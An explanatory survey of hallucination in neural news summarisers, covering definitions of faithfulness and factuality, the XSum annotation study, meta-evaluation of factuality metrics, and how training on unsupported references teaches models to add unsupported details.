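# Hallucination in neural summarisers and the automatic metrics that detect it

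## Summarisation models and what counts as unsupported content

In automatic summarisation, a hallucination is content in a summary that the source document does not support. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the word to computer vision, where it had the favourable sense of filling in detail that a coarse image lacks. In text, it means a fault that is easy to miss because the invented part is usually as fluent as the rest. A single invented detail in the summary of a patient's form could put the patient at risk.

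Few readers check a summary against its source, so researchers have built automatic scores, usually called factuality metrics, to estimate how well the source supports the summary. What a metric should detect depends on how summarisers produce text and on how one defines "supported".

### How a summariser produces text

An extractive summariser joins sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive one produces new wording. See, Liu and Manning (2017) note in *Get To The Point* that copying is easier and keeps grammar and facts largely intact, but it rules out paraphrase, generalisation and the use of outside knowledge.

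The abstractive model that See and colleagues took as their baseline has two parts. An encoder converts the source into a series of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). A decoder then produces the summary one token at a time. At each step it combines the encoder's vectors with the summary so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program selects a likely token, appends it and runs the decoder again. The probability of a whole summary y, given a source D, is therefore a product over the steps t:

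P(y | D) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D)

The decoder also computes new attention weights at every step, which determine how much each source word contributes. When it generates "beat" in "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", for example, it may give the most weight to "victorious" and "win" in the source.

Training uses pairs of a source and a human-written reference summary. The loss at each step is −log P(w*), where w* is the next word of the reference. A model that gave that word a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 would have a loss of 4.6. The loss does not depend on whether the source supports the word. The baseline's output could differ greatly from the source. One article said Nigeria's newly elected president was confident of thwarting criminals, but the baseline wrote that his administration was confident of being able to "destabilize nigeria's economy".

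See and colleagues' remedy, the pointer-generator, can also copy. At each step it computes a number p between 0 and 1 and mixes two distributions:

P(w) = p · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) · (total attention on the places where w occurs in the source)

This helps with rare names, which the baseline often could not produce, but a correctly copied name can still appear in a false sentence.

Current large language models still generate token by token, but most have no separate encoder and process the article, the instruction and the summary so far as one sequence. They also do not need training on a particular summarisation dataset. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) gave models an article and asked for a three-sentence summary. Training to follow instructions mattered more than size. A 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 with this training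 did as well as the 175-billion-parameter version without it.

### Two collections of news articles

Much of the evidence on hallucination comes from two datasets of online news. The first, CNN/DailyMail, pairs articles from the two outlets with the bullet-point highlights published with them. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) adapted it from a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs. Its articles average 781 tokens, and its summaries average 56 tokens in three or four sentences.

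Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum (short for extreme summarisation) to be a dataset on which copying would fail. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which opened with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. The sources average 431 words and the summaries 23. About 36% of the words in the reference summaries do not occur in the source, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83% and 54%.

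Cutting the opening sentence from the article can remove the only mention of a name or date, because a journalist who has given it there has little reason to repeat it. CNN/DailyMail's highlights also have faults, but milder ones. Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each reference summary was faithful. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the average was 0.84 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.37 for XSum.

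### Faithful and factual

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, explain their terms with an XSum article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In the article, Labour's Sadiq Khan is his likely main rival and Boris Johnson is the current mayor. The reference summary, as Maynez and colleagues print it, has Goldsmith contesting "the 2016 London mayoral election". Several models trained on XSum produced summaries of the same article, with these phrases among them:

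| Phrase | Does the article support it? | Is it true? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" | No | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" | No | No | Extrinsic hallucination |
| "2016" | No | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, but factual |

A summary is faithful if the source fully supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Paraphrase and inference both count as support, so the first phrase is faithful although its wording is new. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source. For example, the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but the model connected them wrongly. An extrinsic hallucination cannot be inferred from the source. The article contains "UKIP" and "Goldsmith" but not "Nigel", and the model combined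 the three into a politician who does not exist.

The year is harder to classify. The election did take place in May 2016, and both the reference summary and one model's summary included the date. The article's only clue is that Johnson will step down "next year", so readers can't work out the year unless they know when the BBC published it. The same model's summary also contained a fictitious "Zac Goldwin" seeking to be Labour's candidate, so a single sentence can contain both true and false additions.

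Researchers disagree about whether "2016" is an error. Maynez and colleagues would accept it because good human summaries also draw on background knowledge. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, call such a summary accurate but inconsistent, and want a detector to flag it. Part of their reason is that the summarisers of the time were mostly wrong when they departed from the source. This argument weakens as models' background knowledge improves. A second argument for the strict rule, which holds however good the models are, is that judging faithfulness requires only the source, whereas judging factuality requires some authority on the world, which may not be available for a recent or obscure event.

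The terminology is also inconsistent. Ji and colleagues observe that some authors treat the source as the "fact", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. The name "factuality metric" still reflects this usage, although such metrics measure faithfulness.

### Natural language inference

"Support" has a close relative in an older task. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing crowdworkers a photo caption and asking for three new ones. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with these hypotheses:

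- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise settles neither.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

If the source is the premise and a summary sentence is the hypothesis, the sentence is faithful when the source entails it. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the two remaining labels to define the kinds of hallucination, with contradiction as intrinsic and neutral as extrinsic. In its example, the source reports an earthquake in northern Italy. A summary that puts the earthquake in central Italy is intrinsic, and one that adds seven deaths is extrinsic. This definition of "intrinsic" does not always agree with that of Maynez and colleagues. They class "former London mayor" as intrinsic,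 but it is neutral by the NLI test because nothing in the London article rules out that Khan had once been mayor.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, redefined the terms again to suit language models that answer questions without a source text. They call content extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic if the input contradicts or fails to support it. Under this scheme, "Nigel Goldsmith" would change from extrinsic to intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts these definitions and warns that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from 2020 and from 2025 are therefore not comparable.

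People do not always agree on NLI labels either. When Bowman and colleagues had others re-label part of the corpus, all five labels matched for 58% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.72 for entailment but only 0.60 for neutral, the label that "2016" would receive.

### The edge of support

Much of the difficulty is in deciding what background knowledge a reader may add to the source. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose an everyday test, in which a source P supports a sentence s if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s". Suppose the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence gives the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to affirm the sentence the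 hearer must also know that those three films make up the trilogy, and not everyone does.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that no generic hearer exists, and give such cases a class of their own. Let D be the source, E outside knowledge of the world, and ⊨ the relation "entails". A sentence s is then:

- supported if D ⊨ s
- contradicting if D ⊨ not-s
- out-dependent if D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do
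- fabricated if it fits none of these descriptions

In one of their examples, the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket in the source and wins the Masters Tournament in the summary. Only a reader who knows that the jacket goes to the winner can connect the two. "2016" would also be out-dependent. Across the models in their dataset of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% of sentences on average fell into this grey zone, more than the roughly 6% of GPT-5's sentences that were hallucinations.

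Other work sets a fixed rule for doubtful cases. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a prompt for an LLM judge, a large language model that decides whether a source supports a text. The prompt instructs the judge to accept a claim only if the source directly supports or trivially entails it, and to answer "not faithful" when in doubt. A judge with that instruction should reject many sentences that Maynez and colleagues would welcome.

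### How to tell whether a metric works

To test a metric, researchers compare its scores with human judgements of the same summaries, which they call meta-evaluation. One way is to compute a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (exact opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Three versions are common, and *HaRiM+* (2022) explains how they differ. Pearson's measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman's measures only how consistently one score rises with the other, and Kendall's measures how well the metric puts summaries in the human order. Suppose people give three summaries 1, 2 and 3 points and a metric gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The metric ranks the summaries as people do, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1, but its scores are unevenly spaced, so Pearson's is 0.92. Maynez and colleagues call Spearman's coefficients below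 0.20 very weak, those up to 0.39 weak and those from 0.40 to 0.59 moderate.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes system-level from summary-level correlation. A system-level correlation averages each summariser's scores over all documents, then correlates the averages. A summary-level correlation is calculated across the different summaries of each document, then averaged over documents. Because averaging scores cancels out random errors, a metric can rank summarisers well and still score individual summaries unreliably.

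When the human judgement is a plain yes or no, accuracy seems the natural measure, but it misleads if one answer dominates. In SummEval, one of the datasets that Laban and colleagues use, 90.6% of summaries are supported. A "metric" that passes everything is right 90.6% of the time and detects nothing. Laban and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported summaries and the accuracy on unsupported ones:

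balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported summaries passed ÷ all supported + unsupported summaries flagged ÷ all unsupported)

Balanced accuracy is the average of a metric's accuracy on supported summaries and its accuracy on unsupported ones. A metric that passes every summary scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Suppose 1,000 summaries follow SummEval's proportions, with 906 supported and 94 unsupported. A metric that flags 47 of the 94 and wrongly flags 91 of the 906 has a balanced accuracy of 70%, although its ordinary accuracy is only 86.2%, lower than the 90.6% it would get by passing everything. Balancing matters because the share of supported summaries varies so much between datasets. In Polytope, another of the six datasets in Laban and colleagues' collection, only 6.6% of summaries are supported, so a metric could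 reach 93.4% ordinary accuracy by rejecting everything.

A factuality metric takes a source and a summary, or a single sentence of the summary, and returns a score for how well the source supports that text. A threshold can turn the score into a label of supported or unsupported.

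## How often summarisers added unsupported content in the XSum study

Many of the human judgements that researchers use to test factuality metrics come from the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues. Their annotators found unsupported words in about three quarters of the 2,500 summaries they checked. The rate was about as high for summaries by BBC journalists as for those by models, so some unsupported words may not be errors.

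### Design and results

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. For each article they took the reference summary and the output of four systems trained on XSum:

- PtGen is the pointer-generator of See and colleagues.
- TConvS2S, by Narayan and colleagues, is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics.
- TranS2S is a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and learned from XSum alone.
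- BertS2S has the same design, but its encoder and decoder start from BERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of general text.

The researchers also tuned a version of GPT, which produced the fictitious name "Zac Goldwin", but they left this model out because it scored poorly on automatic metrics.

The annotators were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies. Three of them read each article and summary, marked every span of words that the article did not support, and labelled each span as intrinsic or extrinsic. They had strict instructions to ignore the summary's quality. Their word-by-word agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.67 and 0.73.

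A summary counted as hallucinated if it had at least one word that all three annotators marked. All other summaries counted as faithful. The last row of the table adds unfaithful summaries that turned out to be true in a separate check.

| Share of summaries | PtGen | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BertS2S | Journalists (references) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | 19.9% | 17.7% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 7.4% |
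| Extrinsic hallucination | 63.3% | 71.5% | 68.1% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Either kind | 75.3% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Faithful | 24.7% | 21.5% | 20.7% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Faithful or true | 27.3% | 26.9% | 25.3% | 34.7% | not checked |

The intrinsic and extrinsic rates add up to more than the total because some summaries contain both kinds of hallucination. Pretraining lowered the total rate by only about six percentage points (BertS2S against TranS2S). PtGen's ability to copy gave it the lowest extrinsic rate and the highest intrinsic rate.

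In these rates, a sentence with one unsupported year counts the same as a sentence that is invented throughout. PtGen had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BertS2S, but its unsupported spans were longer, averaging 8.5 words compared with 6.1. In total, annotators marked 12,075 of PtGen's words as extrinsic and 9,302 of BertS2S's.

The unanimity rule also favours the summariser, since a summary passes if only two of the three annotators mark a word. *TRUE* (2022), which combines 11 datasets for testing factuality metrics, applies a majority vote to the same annotations, with each annotator voting on whether the summary contains any hallucination. Under this rule, 10.2% of the summaries pass, compared with an average of 23.4% under the original rule.

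Maynez and colleagues argued that if hallucination is a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem in longer ones, which are harder to write. That may be true, but the XSum rates do not carry over to longer summaries. *TRUE* counts 81.6% of the summaries in SummEval as consistent, even though it required every expert to give a summary full marks. SummEval's summaries are of CNN/DailyMail articles, which models can summarise largely by copying.

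*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, includes a test that uses the annotations for 1,250 of the summaries. A model answers yes or no to whether the article directly supports each summary. The score is plain rather than balanced accuracy, although only about 10% of such summaries count as supported under the majority vote.

### Why the references did so badly

By this count, the reference summaries, which journalists wrote, did worse than those of two of the four systems. The main reason is that XSum's source texts leave out the article's opening sentence, and some names and dates appear only there. This is also why the references have the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination in the table.

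The reference summaries have less than half the rate of intrinsic hallucination of any system, and some of these cases may be harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined material from the source in a way that the source does not support, but the phrase is accurate. The models were trained on such references, which is one reason they add unsupported content themselves.

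### Checking the summaries against outside sources

To find out how many hallucinations were true, Maynez and colleagues gave annotators 1,869 of the systems' summaries that contained marked words. Only about 1,530 summaries count as hallucinated under the unanimous rule, so this set must also include summaries that only one or two people had marked. Three annotators judged whether each summary was true, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as true only if they found evidence for everything in it.

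Very few of the unfaithful summaries were true. BertS2S did best, with 26.9% of its summaries faithful and another 7.8% unfaithful but true, a total of 34.7%. For the other systems, between 2.6% and 5.4% of summaries were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. By their figures, the share was about 94% for the four systems combined and just under 90% for BertS2S.

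That figure is a share of summaries, not of added facts. The sentence about "Zac Goldwin" and the 2016 election would count as one false summary, although the year is right. A summary also counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, so any split decision counted as an error.

Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references, which journalists wrote, were factual, so they left them out of the factuality check. The study did not test this presumption. If it is right, every reference is acceptable when true additions are allowed, compared with 34.7% of summaries from BertS2S, the best system. If the article must support all the content, 23.1% of the references are acceptable, and BertS2S does better than the references.

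### Counting names and dates separately

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, judged each added fact separately. They extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 XSum summaries generated by BART, a stronger pretrained model. Five annotators (two of the authors and three graduate students) checked whether the article supported each entity and, if not, whether outside sources did.

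| Type of entity | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", which is in the article |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% | A chameleon found in a "Cardiff" park, where the article names only the park |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% | A siege at the "Waverley" cafe in Sydney, which was not the cafe's name |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea" as the site of a power station, when it was a victim's home town |

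At least 51% of the 862 unsupported entities in the middle two rows were true. The share could be higher because the annotators counted an entity as non-factual if they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it.

The figure is compatible with the earlier finding that over 90% were erroneous. Cao and colleagues used BART, a better model than the four in the earlier study. They looked only at entities, so they counted a true name as correct even if the rest of the sentence was false, and they did not count invented events or relations between correctly named people.

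They then tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. Let e be an entity, c the rest of the summary and D the source. One masked language model, which predicts missing words, estimates the probability of e without the source, and another estimates it with the source:

prior = P(e | c)

posterior = P(e | c, D)

The idea is that the source should make a correct entity more likely, even if the entity does not appear in it. For example, an article about a park and the Welsh branch of the RSPCA makes "Cardiff" a reasonable guess. The average posterior probability was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. A classifier then compared each entity with the 20 most similar labelled ones, using the prior and posterior probabilities and whether the entity appears in the source.

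The classifier correctly judged whether an entity was true for 91.0% of entities, compared with 81.3% for a simple rule that calls an entity false if it does not appear in the source. It was hardly better than the rule at judging whether the source supports an entity (93.1% against 92.9%). When sorting entities into supported, true addition and false addition, it recognised 85% of the true additions but only 56% of the false ones, so using it to let true additions through would also have let through many false ones.

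Language models later had similar trouble. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,336 summaries, split evenly between those that were correct, those with a true addition and those with a false one. After "Belfast", for example, they inserted either "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.46 on a measure that combines precision and recall over the three classes, where random guessing scored 0.32. Looking up evidence raised its score to 0.50. The models struggled most with true additions, and Qi and colleagues thought this was because the models' own knowledge biased their assessment of the source.

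### Whether a true addition is an error

Maynez and colleagues defend adding true information that is not in the article, because a summary is written in its author's words and for a particular audience. A good match report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues make the same case with an article that identifies a politician only as "Mr Juncker". BART expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps the reader see why his proposals on migration matter.

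*TRUE* takes the strict view, arguing that support by the source is a better-defined task because judgements of truth depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. In the XSum study, however, annotators agreed more closely on whether summaries were true (0.88 to 0.91) than on which words were unsupported (0.67 to 0.73), although the two tasks differ and news events are easier to look up than many other things.

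Rashkin and colleagues are strict for a more practical reason. They want to judge whether a statement follows from its source separately from whether that source is reliable, so their test covers only the first question and they leave the second to another measure.

How strictly to define unsupported content also depends on the summary's use. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical documents, uses a prompt that defines any statement requiring inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge as unsupported. This is stricter than the XSum study, which allowed inference. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) takes a middle position, requiring facts about the patient to come from the hospital record but allowing general medical knowledge and advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, to come from elsewhere. This seems sensible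 for a patient's summary, since standard reminders don't pose the danger that an invented diagnosis does.

The rule for what counts as a hallucination can change how models rank. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), people labelled unsupported passages in summaries by ten language models as unwanted, questionable or benign. A benign passage is one that readers would accept because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when only unwanted passages counted, with 49.2% of its summaries affected. When all three labels counted, 83.6% were affected and the model fell to joint seventh. These rates are high because *FaithBench* used source texts whose summaries had caused automatic detectors to disagree. Annotators agreed much less about the two milder labels, so a lenient standard is harder to apply consistently.

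*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that evaluators should state, for each evaluation, what they treat as the truth and how they resolve conflicts between sources. In its example of a summarised earnings report, only the article counts as the truth, even if outside knowledge contradicts it. Stating these rules would make clear what a published rate means, but it wouldn't settle which rule is right.

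### People and current models compared

The same dispute affects claims that language models now summarise more faithfully than people. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had annotators count sentences with hallucinations in summaries by GPT-4 and by people, treating anything absent from the source as a hallucination. There were five tasks, each with 50 sources. The human summaries had more such sentences in four tasks. The gaps were largest for summaries of several news articles (62 sentences against GPT-4's 5) and of computer code (46 against 9).

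Most of the human hallucinations in those two tasks were extrinsic (73% and 89%), and Pu and colleagues did not report whether these were true. If all extrinsic additions, by people and by GPT-4, were true and therefore acceptable, about 5 human sentences and 6 GPT-4 sentences would still count as hallucinated for code. For news, the figures would be about 17 and 3, so a more lenient standard could explain the gap for code but not for news.

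In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets. Four automatic methods split each summary into small claims and checked them against both the source and the web. On a scale from 0 to 1, human summaries scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries.

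Liu and colleagues argue that checking against the source alone is unfair to people, who more often add background deliberately, whereas models more often invent it. They tested this by repeating the evaluation without the web:

| Dataset | People | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (Chinese novels) | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews (research papers for general readers) | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
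| DiverseSumm (several news articles) | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA (scientific talks) | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum (EU law) | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

SciNews is the only dataset where the choice of standard changes whether people or models score higher. Its human summaries are news articles about research papers, whose writers explain the science with knowledge that is not in the paper. When the web counts as additional evidence, the score of these summaries rises to about the level of the other datasets. People score higher on the other four datasets under both standards, so the standard alone cannot explain why this study and that of Pu and colleagues disagree. The two studies also differ in their datasets, models and unit of counting, and Pu and colleagues relied on human annotators while Liu and colleagues used automatic checks.

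Those checks also have weaknesses. GPT-5.4, one of the models being compared, did the checking for all four methods. The human summaries are publicly available, so a web search might return the summary itself, or a copy, as evidence. That could inflate the human scores in the main comparison, but not those in the table, where the methods could use only the source.

Crowdworkers who saw the sources and did not know who had written each summary also rated the human ones as more faithful. Liu and colleagues then commissioned 120 new summaries from people who were not allowed to use AI, so that no model could have seen them in training. With these summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five datasets, including SciNews.

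## Why summarisation models write what the source does not say

Researchers have proposed several causes of unsupported content, including the training loss and the way each word is selected. They have tested some causes by changing the training data, the loss or the word selection and measuring whether unsupported content became rarer. For others they have only a correlation, which may have another explanation. Most of these experiments used models from before 2023, many of them trained on XSum or CNN/DailyMail, so some of the causes may no longer affect current language models.

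### A loss that rewards likely guesses

One XSum article is about a rugby player who has re-signed for his club. It calls him "Lam" and never gives his first name, but the reference summary begins "Bristol flanker Jack Lam". Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, use this pair to show what models learn from such references. The loss for a reference summary y of n tokens is the sum of the losses for its tokens:

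L = −[log P(y₁ | D) + log P(y₂ | y₁, D) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, D)]

If a reference summary contains "Jack" and "Lam" but the article supports only "Lam", the training loss still includes a term for each word. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of both words.

Suppose ten training articles each give only a player's surname. Four of the reference summaries add "Jack", two add "Tom", two add "Will" and two use the surname alone, and nothing in the articles indicates which to expect. The table compares a cautious model, which nearly always continues with the surname, with a model that guesses in proportion to these frequencies.

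| Next word | Occurrences in ten references | Probability in the cautious model | Probability in the guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack" | 4 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| "Tom" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| "Will" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| The surname | 2 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| **Average loss** | | **3.69** | **1.33** |

The guessing model has a much lower loss, and no other set of probabilities would give a lower one. Training therefore pushes a model towards guessing. If a program then selects the most likely word for a new player, it writes "Jack", whatever the player's name is.

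Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that log loss becomes infinite if the model gives even one reference a probability of zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to every kind of reference, including those with added facts. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, and found that 35% contained facts that were not in the source. For example, one headline added "Thursday" to a report that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others, so learning to add days, names and numbers can reduce a model's loss considerably.

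### Removing unsupported references

If models learn from their references to add content, references with less unsupported content should make them add less. In the XSum study, 76.9% of the references contained unsupported words, and the problem also occurs in other languages. *mFACE* (2022) applied an NLI model to the references of XLSum, a dataset in 45 languages. In all but three languages, the model classified fewer than half of the references as entailed by the source.

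Cao and colleagues divided XSum's training data into about 50,000 pairs in which the source contained every entity in the reference and about 150,000 in which it did not contain them all. They trained models on mixtures of the two, varying the proportions but keeping the total size fixed. As the share of unsupported references grew, the models produced fewer correct entities, according to the researchers' own classifier, while their word overlap with the references rose.

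Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, removed unsupported material from training data by deleting every reference sentence that contained a name missing from the source. Since each XSum reference has only one sentence, this removed about 34% of the dataset's training pairs. When trained on the unfiltered data, BART summarised an article about coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands by comparing them with people in "the UK", which the article did not mention. After training on the filtered data, it no longer made the comparison.

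Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation does not require checking references against the source. It first trains a model on all the data, then ignores the references with the highest loss, on the assumption that the source does not support them.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, kept the references but skipped individual words:

L = −Σ Mₜ · log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D)

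Here Mₜ is 0 if a detector marks the word as unsupported, and 1 otherwise. If the detector marks "Jack", the model still learns from the rest of the sentence. Goyal and Durrett trained the detector on 2,000 annotated summaries from the XSum study.

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, compared truncation with removing whole training pairs. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a name, number or date that was not in the source. The table gives the results for XSum.

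| Study | Change to training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | Remove references with unmatched names | Names in summaries that occur in the source | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| Goyal and Durrett | Loss truncation | Human judgements of "factual" | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| Goyal and Durrett | Skip unsupported words | Human judgements of "factual" | 37.4% | 46.5% |
| Flores and Cohan | Loss truncation | Summaries with an unmatched entity | 76.9% | 72.6% |
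| Flores and Cohan | Remove pairs with unmatched entities | Summaries with an unmatched entity | 76.9% | 69.3% |

(The 76.9% in the table refers to summaries by a model, and it matches the rate for XSum's references only by chance.)

All five changes made unsupported content rarer, so the references cause some of it. But most of the gains are small, and the largest relative gain comes from an easy test, in which Nan and colleagues used only articles that contained every name in the reference and ignored dates and numbers. Goyal and Durrett's result is more convincing because seven crowdworkers judged each summary, although they saw only 50 articles. Even after this training, more than half of the judgements were "not factual". The detector is one reason, since it missed about 16% of the unsupported words in its test data.

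Loss truncation did better in Kang and Hashimoto's own experiment on Gigaword, where they ignored the 60% of headlines with the highest loss. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The average was 3.79 for the new method, 3.63 for the original headlines and 3.51 for the best result from ordinary training. But the new method also generated many headlines and chose one from the 10% to which the model gave the highest probability. They did not have people rate the accuracy of truncation without this step, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from truncation.

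On XSum, a reference's loss was a poor indicator of whether the source supported it. After one round of training, the average loss was 0.049 for references with unmatched entities and 0.043 for the others, so no threshold could separate them well. Flores and Cohan started from a BART model that had already been trained on XSum, which may be why unmatched entities no longer produced a high loss.

Summarisation models can learn to add unsupported details from the reference summaries they are trained on. In Cochrane, a dataset of medical abstracts with expert-written summaries, some reference summaries give a date to which the evidence is current, though the abstract contains no date. Models trained on these pairs reproduced the phrase with wrong dates. Removing every pair whose summary named an entity missing from the abstract lowered the hallucination rate from 69.3% to 37.1%, but left only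 245 of 3,568 training pairs.

*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) used an NLI model to delete unsupported sentences from chart summaries. Human evaluators found significantly fewer hallucinations after filtering. However, the filter left unsupported material in 31 of the 100 training summaries that the researchers checked, and 4 of 50 generated summaries still contained extrinsic hallucinations. The summaries also became shorter because the filter deleted sentences.

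### When in training the habit appears

To see how unsupported statements develop during training, Goyal, Xu and colleagues saved two pretrained summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, at ten points and used each saved version to summarise 800 articles. They had expected errors to become rarer as training went on.

Early in training, BART mostly copied from the source. On XSum, it used as much new wording as the references after about 10% of its training. Its word-overlap score continued to rise, from 41.9 to 44.7, but an automatic detector also found errors in more and more sentences. The model came to resemble the references partly by learning their unsupported details. On CNN/DailyMail, errors and new wording increased at the same points in training, but this is only a correlation.

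The same order holds for individual words. One reference summary concerns a suspect package at a politician's office. The probability of "package", which is in the article, was high early in training, while the probability of "Party", which is annotated as unsupported, rose only later and stayed lower.

Because of this difference, Goyal, Xu and colleagues tried ignoring the half of the words with the highest loss, starting halfway through training on XSum. In the reference about Lam, this removed "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018" but kept "Lam". It also kept the end of "flanker", which is easy to predict once the model has the beginning. The detector found fewer errors than after ordinary training, and the summaries used about as much new wording. Ignoring whole references with a high loss did not help, probably because only three or four words in a 20-word summary are wrong, too few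 to raise the average loss much.

No people checked these summaries, but Goyal and Durrett's human judgements show the same pattern, with a larger gain from skipping words than from dropping references. Longer training on unreliable references can therefore raise a summariser's word-overlap scores while making it less faithful.

### When expectations outweigh the source

A model also learns which words usually occur together, and these associations can cause errors even when its reference summaries are sound. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a PEGASUS summary of an article about Americans who could not be evacuated safely. The summary named Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who does not appear in the article. Other articles in the training data connect him with Yemen, so the model probably learned the association from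 them.

Such additions should be more likely when the source gives little guidance about the next word. Researchers measure this uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ P(w) · log P(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one word has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more words. In the earlier example, it is 0.17 for the cautious model and 1.33 for the guessing one.

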